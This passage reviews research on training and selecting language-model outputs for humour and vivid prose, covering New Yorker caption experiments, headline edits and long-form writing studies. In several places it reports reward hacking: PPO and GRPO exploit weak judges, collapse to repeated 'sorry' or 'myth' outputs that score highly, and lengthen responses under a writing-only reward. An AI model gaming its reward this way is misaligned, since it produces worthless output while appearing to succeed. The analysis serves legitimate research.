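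The published PPO result is from iteration 10. The researchers chose settings and stopping points using the same kind of GPT-4 comparison that they report, so the figures for all the trained versions are probably somewhat inflated.

The decline under PPO is weak evidence about what the starting model could have written. Training improved the captions for ten iterations, then made them worse as it kept optimising for the reward model's score. The starting model may have had no better captions left for training to make more likely, but a misleading reward is enough to explain the decline. Later work has put more effort into the judge. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes one that came close to a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor at ranking captions, and *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) uses SFT and DPO to train a model that scores candidate captions.

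### DPO and human captions

DPO produced the largest improvement in best-pick comparisons. Against the top ten captions, the DPO model won 10.4% of comparisons (19 wins), while the zero-shot version won 1.65% (three wins). Against median captions, the win rate rose from 12.6% to 30.2%.

The DPO result is the most encouraging in the study, but it's weak evidence that reward can raise a model above its own best samples. Unlike best-of-N and PPO, DPO trained the model on pairs drawn from hundreds of thousands of human-written captions, including many that the model might never have written.

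Exposure to human captions can't fully explain DPO's results, because SFT also used them and made the model worse in nearly every comparison. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to imitating captions from the top 1,000, most of which aren't particularly funny. DPO's training pairs at least indicated which captions readers preferred.

Variety probably helped DPO too. Its captions scored 0.71 for diversity, not far below the human groups, while PPO scored 0.60 and SFT 0.58. Best-of-N seems to have raised the average and narrowed the range. DPO's wider range would explain why it lost to best-of-N in three of the four overall comparisons but was far ahead in every best-pick comparison.

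None of the training brought Mistral near the larger models of the time. Without any caption training, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 33.5% of overall comparisons with the top ten human captions, and Claude 3 Opus won 54.4%. The choice of starting model mattered more than anything done to Mistral. The size of the gap is uncertain because the larger models wrote all ten captions in one response, which tends to increase variety.

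### The editor's verdict

According to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude's captions were slightly better than the ten best human ones, but six paid crowd workers preferred Claude's captions only 35.4% of the time, and a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor preferred them 1.6% of the time. He found the human captions better phrased and more concise.

The editor's verdict reflects only his own taste, and he may have recognised some of the winning captions. Still, the three verdicts on the same model range from "slightly better than the best people" to "almost never better". Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of Mistral's captions, so the gains from best-of-N and DPO were measured only with GPT-4 models as judges. Human readers might have noticed a difference between the versions or found them all about equally unfunny.

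### GRPO after learning from good captions

Lange first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on nearly 70,000 captions from the 10% that readers rated highest for 140 cartoons. He then applied GRPO. Fine-tuning only on highly rated captions gave him a better starting point than Zhang and colleagues had.

The reward had two parts. One was the score $s(y)$ that a humour judge gave to a caption $y$. The judge had learned from pairs of human captions and could see the cartoons. The other part, called CoVO, was an attempt to put a theory of humour into numbers. On this theory, a joke presents something that doesn't fit and then gives the reader a way to make sense of it. If $x$ is the description of the cartoon and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ gives the probabilities of the fine-tuned model, the reward is roughly

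$$r(y) = a\,s(y) + b\left[\lambda_v \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is high when the model can predict the cartoon from the caption, so it rewards relevance. The second rewards surprise, and is high when the model gives the caption a low probability. The thesis averages both over the tokens so that length doesn't affect them. The other letters are weights. Lange trained five GRPO versions with different settings, including one that used only the humour judge, one that used only surprise, and one that combined all the terms.

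Each version wrote 100 captions for each of 47 test cartoons. At a temperature of 0.8, the fine-tuned model had an average judge score of 0.847, and all five GRPO versions scored 0.847 or 0.848. Between 68% and 75% of captions were identical, depending on which two versions were compared, so GRPO had hardly changed the model.

Forty-six people then ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings. One caption came from the fine-tuned model, one from the GRPO version with the mixed reward, and one from the top-rated 10% of human captions.

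| Source of caption | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.46 | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 2.23 | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 2.31 | 14.7% | 45.4% |

People ranked the SFT caption above the GRPO caption 51.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance ($p = 0.28$). Everyone ranked the same 20 captions from each model, so the 920 rankings provide less evidence than 920 rankings of different captions would. The results make a large improvement from GRPO unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. Raters also disagreed a lot about some of the cartoons, which is normal for this kind of study. In *HumorGen* (2026), for example, human raters were unanimous on only 31.7% of pairs of jokes.

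### Were there better captions to reward?

If the fine-tuned model almost never wrote a good caption, GRPO would have had almost no good captions to reinforce. Lange checked for this problem indirectly by reading 700 captions for each of two cartoons, pooled from all the versions. One cartoon shows a caveman painting a mammoth on a cave wall while the mammoth poses, and the other shows a knight in armour looking at himself in a tailor's mirrors.

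He judged that 22% of the mammoth captions and 26% of the knight captions made real use of the scene. One of the mammoth captions was "What part of 'draw me large' did you not understand?" Many others were generic, such as "I'm not done." He found no humour in 32% of the mammoth captions and 40% of the knight captions.

At those rates, about 86% to 91% of groups of eight captions would contain at least one that made real use of the scene, so GRPO had plenty of chances to make such captions more common. If the judge had consistently scored them higher than the generic ones, training should have produced some visible change. This reasoning doesn't extend to captions good enough to win the contest, because Lange found only a few that came close to the human ones. He was also the only person classifying the captions.

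The judge was probably too weak to recognise the better captions. On new cartoons it picked the funnier of two human captions 65% of the time, and the rank correlation between its scores and readers' ratings was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. It didn't give noticeably higher scores to captions that readers rated as exceptionally funny.

Some of the judge's mistakes are easy to understand. For a cartoon of hunters camping on a mammoth's back, readers preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only to someone who sees the hunters as a skin complaint. The judge gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray." It had also learned to mark down captions containing an @ sign, which usually came before the author's name. Deleting the name raised the score 70.5% of the time.

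Lange describes the fine-tuned model as nearly saturated, with little room to improve. That can't be right by human standards, because people ranked the human caption above the model's 75% of the time. It may be right on the judge's scale, where the model's captions already beat an ordinary sample of human captions about 60% of the time.

### Ruling out the training method

A bug in the training code could have produced the same flat result, so Lange tested the code with a trivial reward that gave 1 to any caption above a minimum length and 0 to the rest. The average reward rose by 26% over 500 steps, and the model's KL divergence rose from 0.11 to 0.32. With the humour reward, the divergence reached only about 0.05 and the score stayed flat. GRPO could therefore change the model when the reward was simple and consistent.

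He then removed the KL penalty, which in theory should let high-scoring captions become most of the output even if they were very rare at first. After 1,500 steps, the judge's score was still no better than before GRPO, and 70% to 77% of results were still ties with the fine-tuned model. So the penalty wasn't what had prevented improvement.

Training with larger groups of captions, which are more likely to include a rare good one, didn't make the model's captions better either. Its weights changed by almost the same amount with groups of 8, 16 and 32 (0.173%, 0.175% and 0.178%). Ignoring small differences in score, which the judge is most likely to get wrong, also had no effect.

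These tests are less conclusive than they look, because they all used the same very low learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. With the usual optimisers for language models, the total change depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps, so it isn't surprising that the weights moved by almost the same amount each time. Removing the penalty or enlarging the groups might have had more effect at a higher learning rate.

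### What higher learning rates did

Lange also raised the learning rate in three steps, each ten times larger than the last. The highest rate changed the weights by 43% to 55%, instead of 0.18%. In the version trained only on the humour judge, the judge's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the captions did not show a comparable improvement.

At the original rate, the model had written a different caption for each of the 44 cartoons, but after the collapse it gave the same output for all of them. Depending on the version, that output might be nothing but "sorry", the word "myth" repeated, or blank space. The judge scored some of these outputs above the fine-tuned model's real captions.

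Lange had hoped that CoVO, by rewarding relevance and surprise, would keep the model from exploiting the judge, but it made things worse. The versions trained on CoVO alone collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower than the version trained on the judge alone. He also tried adding worthless captions with scores of zero to the judge's training data. Strings of "sorry" still scored above natural captions, and the judge's accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, so he abandoned the idea before using it in GRPO.

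These failures support one claim that optimists about reinforcement learning make in the argument about ceilings, that repeated updates can lead a model to text it almost never sampled at the start. The fine-tuned model would hardly ever have captioned a cartoon with "myth myth myth", yet after reinforcement learning it produced only output like that. The updates led to worthless text here because the reward favoured it. Repeating one word also takes no skill, and an excellent caption may be much harder to reach.

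A learning rate between those Lange tested may work better. His values were a factor of ten apart, so he could have missed a period of improvement like the one Zhang and colleagues saw, where PPO improved the captions for ten iterations before it ruined them. A short run at an intermediate rate, with people checking the captions along the way, might have given a small gain. Lange says that poor settings could explain the negative result, and that it applies to this model and reward rather than to reinforcement learning on humour in general.

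### PPO and DPO on the model's own captions

Other algorithms had the same problem. With PPO, the judge's score rose by 1.9% in the first 50 steps but had dropped below its starting value by step 350. On the test cartoons, the final model scored almost exactly the same as the fine-tuned one.

The DPO experiment is more informative because it differed from the successful one in the earlier study. Lange had the model write 50 captions per cartoon, scored them with the mixed reward, and paired the best 12 with the worst 12. After training on these pairs, he repeated the process with captions from the new model. The first round improved the combined score, but nearly all of the gain came from CoVO. The humour judge's score rose only from 0.845 to 0.851, and the next rounds lost most of the combined gain.

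DPO worked on pairs of human captions ranked by readers, but failed on pairs of the model's own captions ranked by an automatic reward. The failure could mean that a model can't get far by choosing among its own samples, but it could equally be due to a poor reward, because the experiments differed in both who wrote the captions and who ranked them. The models also had different starting points, since Lange's had already learned from top-rated captions. In addition, GPT-4 models judged one experiment, while a specially trained judge scored the other. A cleaner test would be to train the model on pairs of its own captions ranked by people.

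Lange also tested whether the model was failing because it couldn't see the cartoons. He trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that takes images, with a reward for matching the caption to the picture. Its reward fell during training, and the share of unique captions dropped from 76% to 32%. The captions mentioned objects in the picture but tended to describe them rather than joke about them. This model was smaller than the text-only one, so the test doesn't settle whether seeing the cartoon would help a more capable model.

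### Changing one word in a headline

The thesis includes a second task, in which the model makes a news headline funny by replacing one word. In one example from the human-made data, someone replaced "anniversary" with "Kindergarten" in a headline about a report card for President Trump's first-year anniversary, and raters gave the result the maximum score of 3.

Lange again used SFT followed by GRPO. Since each answer is a single word, it's easy to see what training changed. The table shows distinct words as a share of all edits, and how often three of the favourite words appeared.

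| Version | Different words | "dog" | "hair" | "trump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.6% | 101 | 82 | 65 |
| GRPO, humour judge only | 21.9% | 104 | 89 | 57 |
| GRPO, CoVO only | 20.8% | 123 | 126 | 94 |
| GRPO, both | 20.5% | 125 | 124 | 92 |

The GRPO versions mostly used the same words as the fine-tuned model, and those trained with CoVO repeated the most common ones more often. Many of these words come from jokes about Donald Trump's hair. The model had learned that such jokes score well, but not where they fit. For example, every version replaced "attack" with "toupee" in a headline about German police arresting a suspect and preventing a major terrorist attack.

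Of all the results in the thesis, this looks most like reinforcement learning only making existing habits more common, even though the reward was for surprise. CoVO measures how unexpected a word is in its own headline and doesn't discourage reusing that word in the next one, so a model can keep earning the reward by putting "hair" into headlines that have nothing to do with hair.

The headline judge was even weaker than the caption judge. It chose the funnier of two edits 97% of the time on its training data but only 57% of the time on new headlines, where guessing would give 50%. It gave 2.94 to a headline about Puerto Rican migration shaping "tree politics", which people had rated 0.4, and 0.23 to one about a butler bringing Trump a "comb" instead of a Coke, which people had rated 2.6. If the model had written more jokes as good as the second, this judge would probably not have rewarded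 them.

The set-up also limited the model, because during GRPO a program chose at random which noun or verb the model had to replace. A person editing a headline can look for the word that makes a joke possible. Some headlines may have had no funny replacement at the chosen position, whatever model was writing.

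## What happened when models were trained or filtered to write more vivid prose?

Training a model to be vivid should be easier than training it to be funny, because almost any scene has room for a physical detail, while a cartoon may allow only a few good jokes. An early experiment supports this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, on a collection of books, then trained it to continue short excerpts with vivid physical description.

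Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model added up to 24 more, about a sentence or two. People saw four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most vividly descriptive. They were told to consider how much physical detail there was and how vivid it was, and to favour details that gave a strong sense of how the scene looked, sounded or smelled. A reward model learned from 5,000 of these choices, and PPO then trained GPT-2 on the reward model's scores for two million continuations.

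On 1,024 test excerpts, labellers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 86% of the time. More labels hardly helped, as a model trained on 20,000 of the labellers' choices beat the one trained on 5,000 by only 53% to 47%.

One excerpt ends with a traveller called Ailia looking behind her to make sure nobody is following. The untrained model continued with "There were no signs of anyone." The trained model wrote "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight. Her body was tense." This is more vivid, but the excerpt has no character called Kaya. In another of the trained model's continuations, a woman strides out of a door and down a street, although nothing suggests that Ailia is indoors. Labellers chose the more descriptive continuations, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

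The trained model may also have learned a formula. All nine of its continuations printed in the paper for this task mention a part of the body, such as the eyes, lips or hands. Only one of the untrained model's nine does ("his face a mask of pain"). That example shows the untrained model could already write this kind of description, though nine samples are too few to estimate how often it would.

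### Could selection have done the same?

Ziegler and colleagues didn't try best-of-N on this task, but we can estimate its win rate. With a perfect judge, it would be $N/(N+1)$, or 86% at N = 6. (Each test compared two continuations from one model with two from the other, which doesn't change the formula.) Real labellers disagree, so matching the result would take more than six samples, but perhaps not many more.

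PPO moved the model much further than that. The researchers adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence at 6 nats, which best-of-N reaches only when N is about 1,100. So either PPO gained less than it could have from that much divergence, or disagreement among the labellers hid some of the improvement.

The researchers made a related comparison in a simpler experiment, where they trained a smaller GPT-2 to write text that an automatic classifier would rate as positive. Because the classifier could score any text, they could sample many continuations from the starting model and weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. This approximates the best possible solution for a given penalty, which no method can beat at the same divergence from the starting model. PPO was still well short of that optimum after two million continuations, and needed longer training to close most of the gap.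 Its reward kept rising at larger divergences, but estimating the optimum there would have taken too many samples.

### Choosing among edited drafts

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) contains the best test of selection on prose. It started with 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers then edited, making about eight changes to each on average. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

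The researchers describe machine-written text as full of clichés, purple prose, badly built sentences and needless explanation. A judge that learns from edits of such text may give lower scores to some of the description that Ziegler's labellers would have rewarded, because the labellers counted details as well as judging them.

The reward model learned to pick the edited paragraph over the original and to predict the scores. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, it matched the human verdict 74.3% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o. One dataset, which paired human-written passages with machine-written ones, raised that average because the model was right 99.8% of the time on it. The model was right 72.6% of the time on test paragraphs from the editing data and 67.3% when people wrote both passages.

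The selection test then went as follows:

1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 50 drafts each, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing.
2. A version of the same model, fine-tuned on the expert edits, produced 20 edited versions of each draft. It listed the weak phrases, rewrote each one and put the new phrases back into the text.
3. The reward model scored the edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft.
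4. Professional writers, nine in all, ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the edited version with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set.

| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

A random edit ranked only a little above the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. The random edits also seem to have been drawn from those that passed the filter, so unfiltered ones would probably have done worse. But the ranks show only how often the writers preferred each text, and a text can be preferred often while being only slightly better.

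The reward model predicted writers' preferences more reliably when the scores were further apart. When two texts differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. The figure was 80% when they differed by more than three points, and 66% across all pairs.

Separately, Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, and each edit raised the median score by about 0.2. A paragraph with one or two more good edits than another would therefore score only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, and when scores were that close, the writers agreed with the reward model barely more often than chance. The reward model can therefore be used to reject a clearly worse paragraph, but it is little help in choosing between two good ones.

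The experiment doesn't show how good the best drafts from the original GPT-4o or Llama are. The 20 candidates came from a model that had learned from expert edits, so they included some skill that the original model may have lacked. Testing the original model would have meant drawing 20 drafts from it and having the writers rank the best of those as well.

### Reinforcement learning on longer texts

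Three more recent studies used reinforcement learning on texts much longer than a sentence or two. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, trained models to write long articles and stories. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained them on creative writing with detailed instructions, such as word limits. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a model to continue stories. (They are not the Li and colleagues who developed Darling, the method that rewards variety.)

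| Study | Starting model | Source of the reward | Change after training | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing-RL* | Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT on writing | Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, compares each text with a reference | Creative-writing score from 70.2 to 73.2 out of 100 | Language model |
| *RLMR* | Qwen2.5 32B | Reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs, plus a check on instructions | Writing score from 6.1 to 7.9 out of 10 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
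| *Rewarding Creativity* | Qwen 72B, after extra training on stories and SFT | A trained model compares two continuations and explains its choice | Won 72.4% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 17.5% | People |

The first and third studies reward a text for beating another text, which requires choosing how good the other text should be. *Writing-RL* gives the model 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For each prompt, the model first competes against a reference text about as good as its own writing. Each time it wins, a slightly better reference, written by a stronger model, replaces the old one.

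An experiment with fixed references shows why this helps. The starting model scored 83.7 on WritingBench, a test that covers many kinds of writing. Training against texts by Qwen-Plus raised the score to 87.0, but training against the best available reference for each prompt lowered it to 82.5. Early in training, the model beat those best references so rarely that it had few successes to learn from, much as a model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every caption fails.

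Using the starting model's own texts as references raised the score to 86.8, almost as much as using Qwen-Plus's texts. So the model could make nearly all of that improvement without a reward for matching a stronger writer. The references affected only the reward, and the model wasn't trained to imitate them. When Lei and colleagues did fine-tune the model to imitate the references, its creative-writing score fell slightly, from 70.2 to 68.9.

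*Rewarding Creativity* compares the model's continuations with one another. In each group, it picks one at random as the reference, and each of the others earns +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. The standard therefore rises as the model improves. But a continuation that earns +1 can still be dull, because it only has to be better than another of the model's recent attempts.

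*RLMR* deals with the opposite problem, a text that scores well for its prose but ignores the instructions. Suppose that a group has $n$ texts with rewards $r_i$, and $k$ of them break an instruction. The method deducts at least

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

from the reward of each of those texts. Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the texts that break an instruction, and $\gamma$ is how far below the group's average they have to end up. In the paper's example, three texts have rewards that add up to 19, and one with a reward of 8 breaks an instruction. With $\gamma$ at 1, the deduction is $(24+3-19)/2 = 4$. The text's reward falls to 4, the group's average becomes 5, and GRPO makes the text less likely however well written it is.

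The check also prevented a simple kind of reward hacking. When Liao and colleagues trained the same model on the writing score alone, its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and it followed instructions less well than before training. A longer text has room for more description, so a reward for vividness could easily have the same effect. GPT-2's responses could not grow this way in the 2019 experiment because they were limited to 24 tokens.

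### Did readers notice the difference?

The scores for *Writing-RL* come from language models, but not from the one that gave the rewards. On the creative-writing test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained 3 points, a 14-billion-parameter version gained 4 and Llama 3.1 8B gained 5. All three gained 3 to 4 points on WritingBench, but the model that scored that test had also helped to choose the training prompts. People compared the trained models with the best fine-tuned alternatives on 100 prompts and preferred the trained models more often.

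The human evidence for *RLMR* is harder to interpret. On 200 tasks, people preferred the RLMR model's texts to those of a model trained on the writing score alone in 45.5% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained on a simple average of the two rewards in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a human win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. The comparisons on the 200 tasks were between trained models, so they don't show how much readers would prefer the RLMR model to the one it started from.

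*Rewarding Creativity* reports the strongest result from human evaluation, on 300 new prompts. Its trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 59.1% wins and 25.4% losses. It is less clear whose taste the model learned, because the paper describes the judge's training data in two ways. According to the main text, professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 of the training pairs, and language models supplied additional labels. In an appendix, the preference data is described as coming from language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 500 separate pairs labelled by screenwriters, the judge's choices matched theirs 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model.

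Readers in the three studies were not asked which text was more vivid. The guidelines for *RLMR*'s human raters emphasised accuracy, logical flow, depth and how much editing a text would need. In *Rewarding Creativity*, people chose the better story overall and also rated coherence, creativity and engagement. The trained models may well have written more striking images, but they could also have won by making fewer mistakes. Only the GPT-2 experiment directly tested whether reward could make prose more vivid.

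### The missing comparison with best-of-N

All three studies compared the trained model with single texts from other models. Their main results don't compare it with the best of several texts from the starting model, so they can't show whether training achieved more than selection alone would have.

The gains are small enough that training may only have helped the model produce, in fewer attempts, stories it could already write. Excluding ties, the trained model in *Rewarding Creativity* beat its starting model in about 80% of comparisons. A perfect judge would achieve the same win rate by choosing the best of four stories from the starting model. A judge that picks the better of two stories 68% of the time would need to choose from roughly 30, if quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves. This is a rough estimate, but generating 30 stories per prompt is practical.

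*StoryAlign* (2026) tested selection by training a reward model on human-written stories and human preferences, then using it for best-of-N. It found that this model generally chose better stories than other reward models did, and that existing reward models often preferred machine-written stories to human ones. A poor judge could therefore make either selection or training look useless in a comparison of the two.

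### Vivid sentences and good stories

Selection works better for vivid details than for whole stories because it can work on one sentence at a time. Suppose that a model makes a sentence vivid 20% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the other sentences. It would then write a passage of ten vivid sentences about once in ten million attempts. But if the model writes 20 versions of each sentence, or 200 sentences in total, and a perfect judge picks a vivid one, if there is one, before the model continues, the chance of getting all ten is about 89%.

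The editing system of Chakrabarty and colleagues gets some of the same benefit by replacing only the weak phrases in a paragraph. Sentence-level vividness should also be fairly easy to teach with reinforcement learning, because if a starting model already writes the occasional striking detail, most groups of samples will contain some to reward.

Ten vivid sentences in a row may still make a bad passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which a language model compared a restaurant scene by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with its own version. It rated its own version higher, praising the imagery and calling Ernaux's descriptions literal. The model's version has reflections "dim in the restaurant's mirror" and a narrator who explains that this was the moment when social class became visible, while Ernaux describes a white, tasteless dish made with "pig slop". A judge that rewards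 imagery one phrase at a time would probably favour the model's version, even though the plainness of Ernaux's is part of its effect.

Other qualities depend on the whole text. An ending may give an early scene a new meaning, or a detail that seemed decorative may turn out to matter. A judge can't detect this from one sentence, so selection has to compare complete stories. If a model writes such a story once in 10,000 attempts (another invented figure), a 95% chance of getting one requires 30,000 samples, or 60 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per story. The judge also has to read every story closely enough to notice the connection.

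Standard GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage, so when a story scores well because of its ending, the update also reinforces the dull paragraphs in the middle. This matters little for short continuations, but the models in *Writing-RL* could write up to 10,000 tokens and got a single reward of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the whole text. That makes it hard to learn which choices made the story work. With enough samples, the effect of dull passages should average out, as long as good endings appear often enough to be rewarded.

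One way around this is to settle the plan before writing the scenes. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the prompt supplied the characters, background and outline. For the fine-tuning examples, a language model inferred these from published novels, and the model being trained learned to imitate excerpts up to 2,000 characters long. The later gains from reinforcement learning therefore show that the model got better at carrying out a plan, but not that it got better at inventing a plot.

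Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the plan from the quality of the prose. They gave several language models either a 30-word prompt or a detailed one of 150 to 200 words, then scored the results using a reward model with some additional training on published human writing. With short prompts, the language models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while the original passages by award-winning authors had a median of 8.9. With detailed prompts, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 7, while creative-writing students working from the same details reached 8.6.

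These models wrote better when someone else supplied the content, but still not as well as the students, which suggests weaknesses in both invention and prose. However, all the scores came from a reward model trained to give 10 to paragraphs by award-winning authors and 7.5 to published work by students. An earlier version could tell human from machine writing almost perfectly, so part of the gap may reflect whether a human wrote the text rather than how good it is. Training on whole books by admired authors might narrow the gap, but that would give the model new writing to learn from, which selection alone can't do.

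## Is the limit in the model that writes or in the judge that chooses?

When selection or training produces disappointing texts, the starting model may have written nothing better, or the judge may have passed over something better. Most of the experiments on captions and prose can't separate these explanations, because nobody had people rate all the texts the judge rejected. We can at least calculate how much a judge's mistakes lower the quality of the resulting texts.

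### What a judge's mistakes cost

Suppose that 1% of a model's captions are hits, and that a judge flags 80% of the hits and 10% of the misses (invented numbers). Out of 10,000 captions, the judge would flag 80 of the 100 hits and 990 of the 9,900 misses, so only about 7.5% of the flagged captions would be hits. Drawing a million captions would produce a hundred times as many flagged captions, but the percentage of hits among them would be the same.

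In general, if $p$ is the hit rate, $s$ the share of hits that the judge flags and $f$ the share of misses that it flags, then

$$\text{odds that a flagged caption is a hit} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

The judge in the example multiplies the odds by 8. The next table keeps $s$ at 80% and gives the share of flagged captions that are hits.

| Hit rate | Judge flags 10% of misses | 1% of misses | 0.1% of misses |
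|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

A model that writes ten times as many hits helps about as much as a judge that wrongly accepts a tenth as many misses. So when results are poor, it may be wrong to call either one the limit, since improving either would help.

Several judges can do better than one if they make different mistakes. If captions also had to pass a second judge with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, 39% of the captions that passed both would be hits. A third such judge would raise this to 84%. Asking one language model three times wouldn't achieve this, because it would repeat many of its mistakes.

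Best-of-N usually relies on scores rather than flags. Let $Q$ be a caption's true quality and $S$ the judge's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If both follow bell curves (strictly, a joint normal distribution), then

$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is the part of the quality that the judge can't detect. It averages zero whatever the score. Picking the highest of N scores gives an average $S$ of $M_N$, the expected maximum, but does nothing for $E$. The average true quality of the chosen caption is therefore $\rho M_N$.

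| Judge's correlation with quality | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A better judge improves the chosen caption far more than a larger batch does. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with caption quality, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 captions raises expected quality by 0.88 standard deviations. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 would need more than 100,000 captions to achieve the same gain.

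The judge that Lange used for GRPO was near the bottom of this range. Its rank correlation with readers' ratings (Kendall's $\tau$) averaged 0.129 over the test cartoons. This is roughly the share of caption pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, the ordinary correlation is $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, or 0.20. This judge's pick from 100 captions would then be only 0.50 standard deviations better than average, less than the 0.56 that a perfect judge would gain by choosing between two.

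The judge was 65% accurate on test pairs, but those pairs left out captions with nearly equal ratings. On randomly chosen pairs, a $\tau$ of 0.129 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%.

The true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.20, since readers' ratings contain noise. It could also be lower, because Lange measured it on human captions, while during training the judge ranked captions by a single model, which probably differ less from one another. The bell-curve formula also assumes that a larger batch never makes the result worse, which is false when the judge ranks "sorry" above a real caption.

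### How well can a judge predict what readers find funny?

Other caption judges have done much better. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* tested language models and five experts, including cartoonists and editors, on pairs of human captions. In the easier test, one caption came from readers' top ten and the other from around rank 1,000. In the harder test, they came from around ranks 30 and 300.

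| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations of the jokes | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Majority vote of the five experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| o3, prompted | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, prompted | 51.8% | 50.6% |

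The fine-tuning used only 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons. Telling a model to judge as a *New Yorker* reader or a cartoonist made little difference. Understanding the joke wasn't enough either, because the prompted model still lacked information about which jokes this particular audience liked. An expert found that more than 85% of the explanations written by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, captured the humour, but adding them to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%.

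Some of the model's errors came from the descriptions of the cartoons rather than from its taste. Nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions contained a mistake or left out something important. One described a turtle facing a snake, when the cartoon showed a snake swallowing a calf-like animal. Correcting the descriptions raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.7%.

The best expert in *Humor in AI*, former *New Yorker* cartoon editor Bob Mankoff, was right 94% of the time when comparing groups of human captions, well ahead of both GPT-4 judges. Groups are easier to judge than single captions because one odd caption matters less among ten.

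We can't put these percentages directly into the best-of-N formula, because the pairs were not random. But a contest has about 6,000 captions, so if quality and scores follow bell curves, we can estimate how far apart the captions in each pair were. This gives a correlation with readers' taste of roughly 0.5 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 0.24 to 0.35 for the prompted version. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 1.25 standard deviations by choosing from 100 captions, two and a half times what Lange's judge would gain from the same captions.

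The paper suggests using its fine-tuned model to select generated captions, but doesn't report testing this. The model's accuracy on human captions might not carry over to generated ones. The reward model in *Humor in AI* was also fairly accurate on human captions, and PPO training on its scores still ended in reward hacking.

The harder pairs also show a limit that no judge can fully remove, because readers disagree with each other. Even the best expert agreed with readers only 68% of the time. When a model has already written several good captions, there may be no reliable way to say which is best.

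Newer models don't seem to have acquired the right taste on their own. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 4,947 rounds from online games of Cards Against Humanity, in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. The models saw each round twice and picked the player's card between 13% and 18% of the time, where chance is 10%. A rule based only on each card's popularity did slightly better, at 19%.

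Low agreement with a single player doesn't prove bad taste, because another player might have picked a different card. Fettach and colleagues could not measure from their data how often two people would agree. The more informative result is that pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any model agreed with the players. Four of the five models chose jokes about bodies and bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for the players. All five picked cards about politics or identity less often than the players did.

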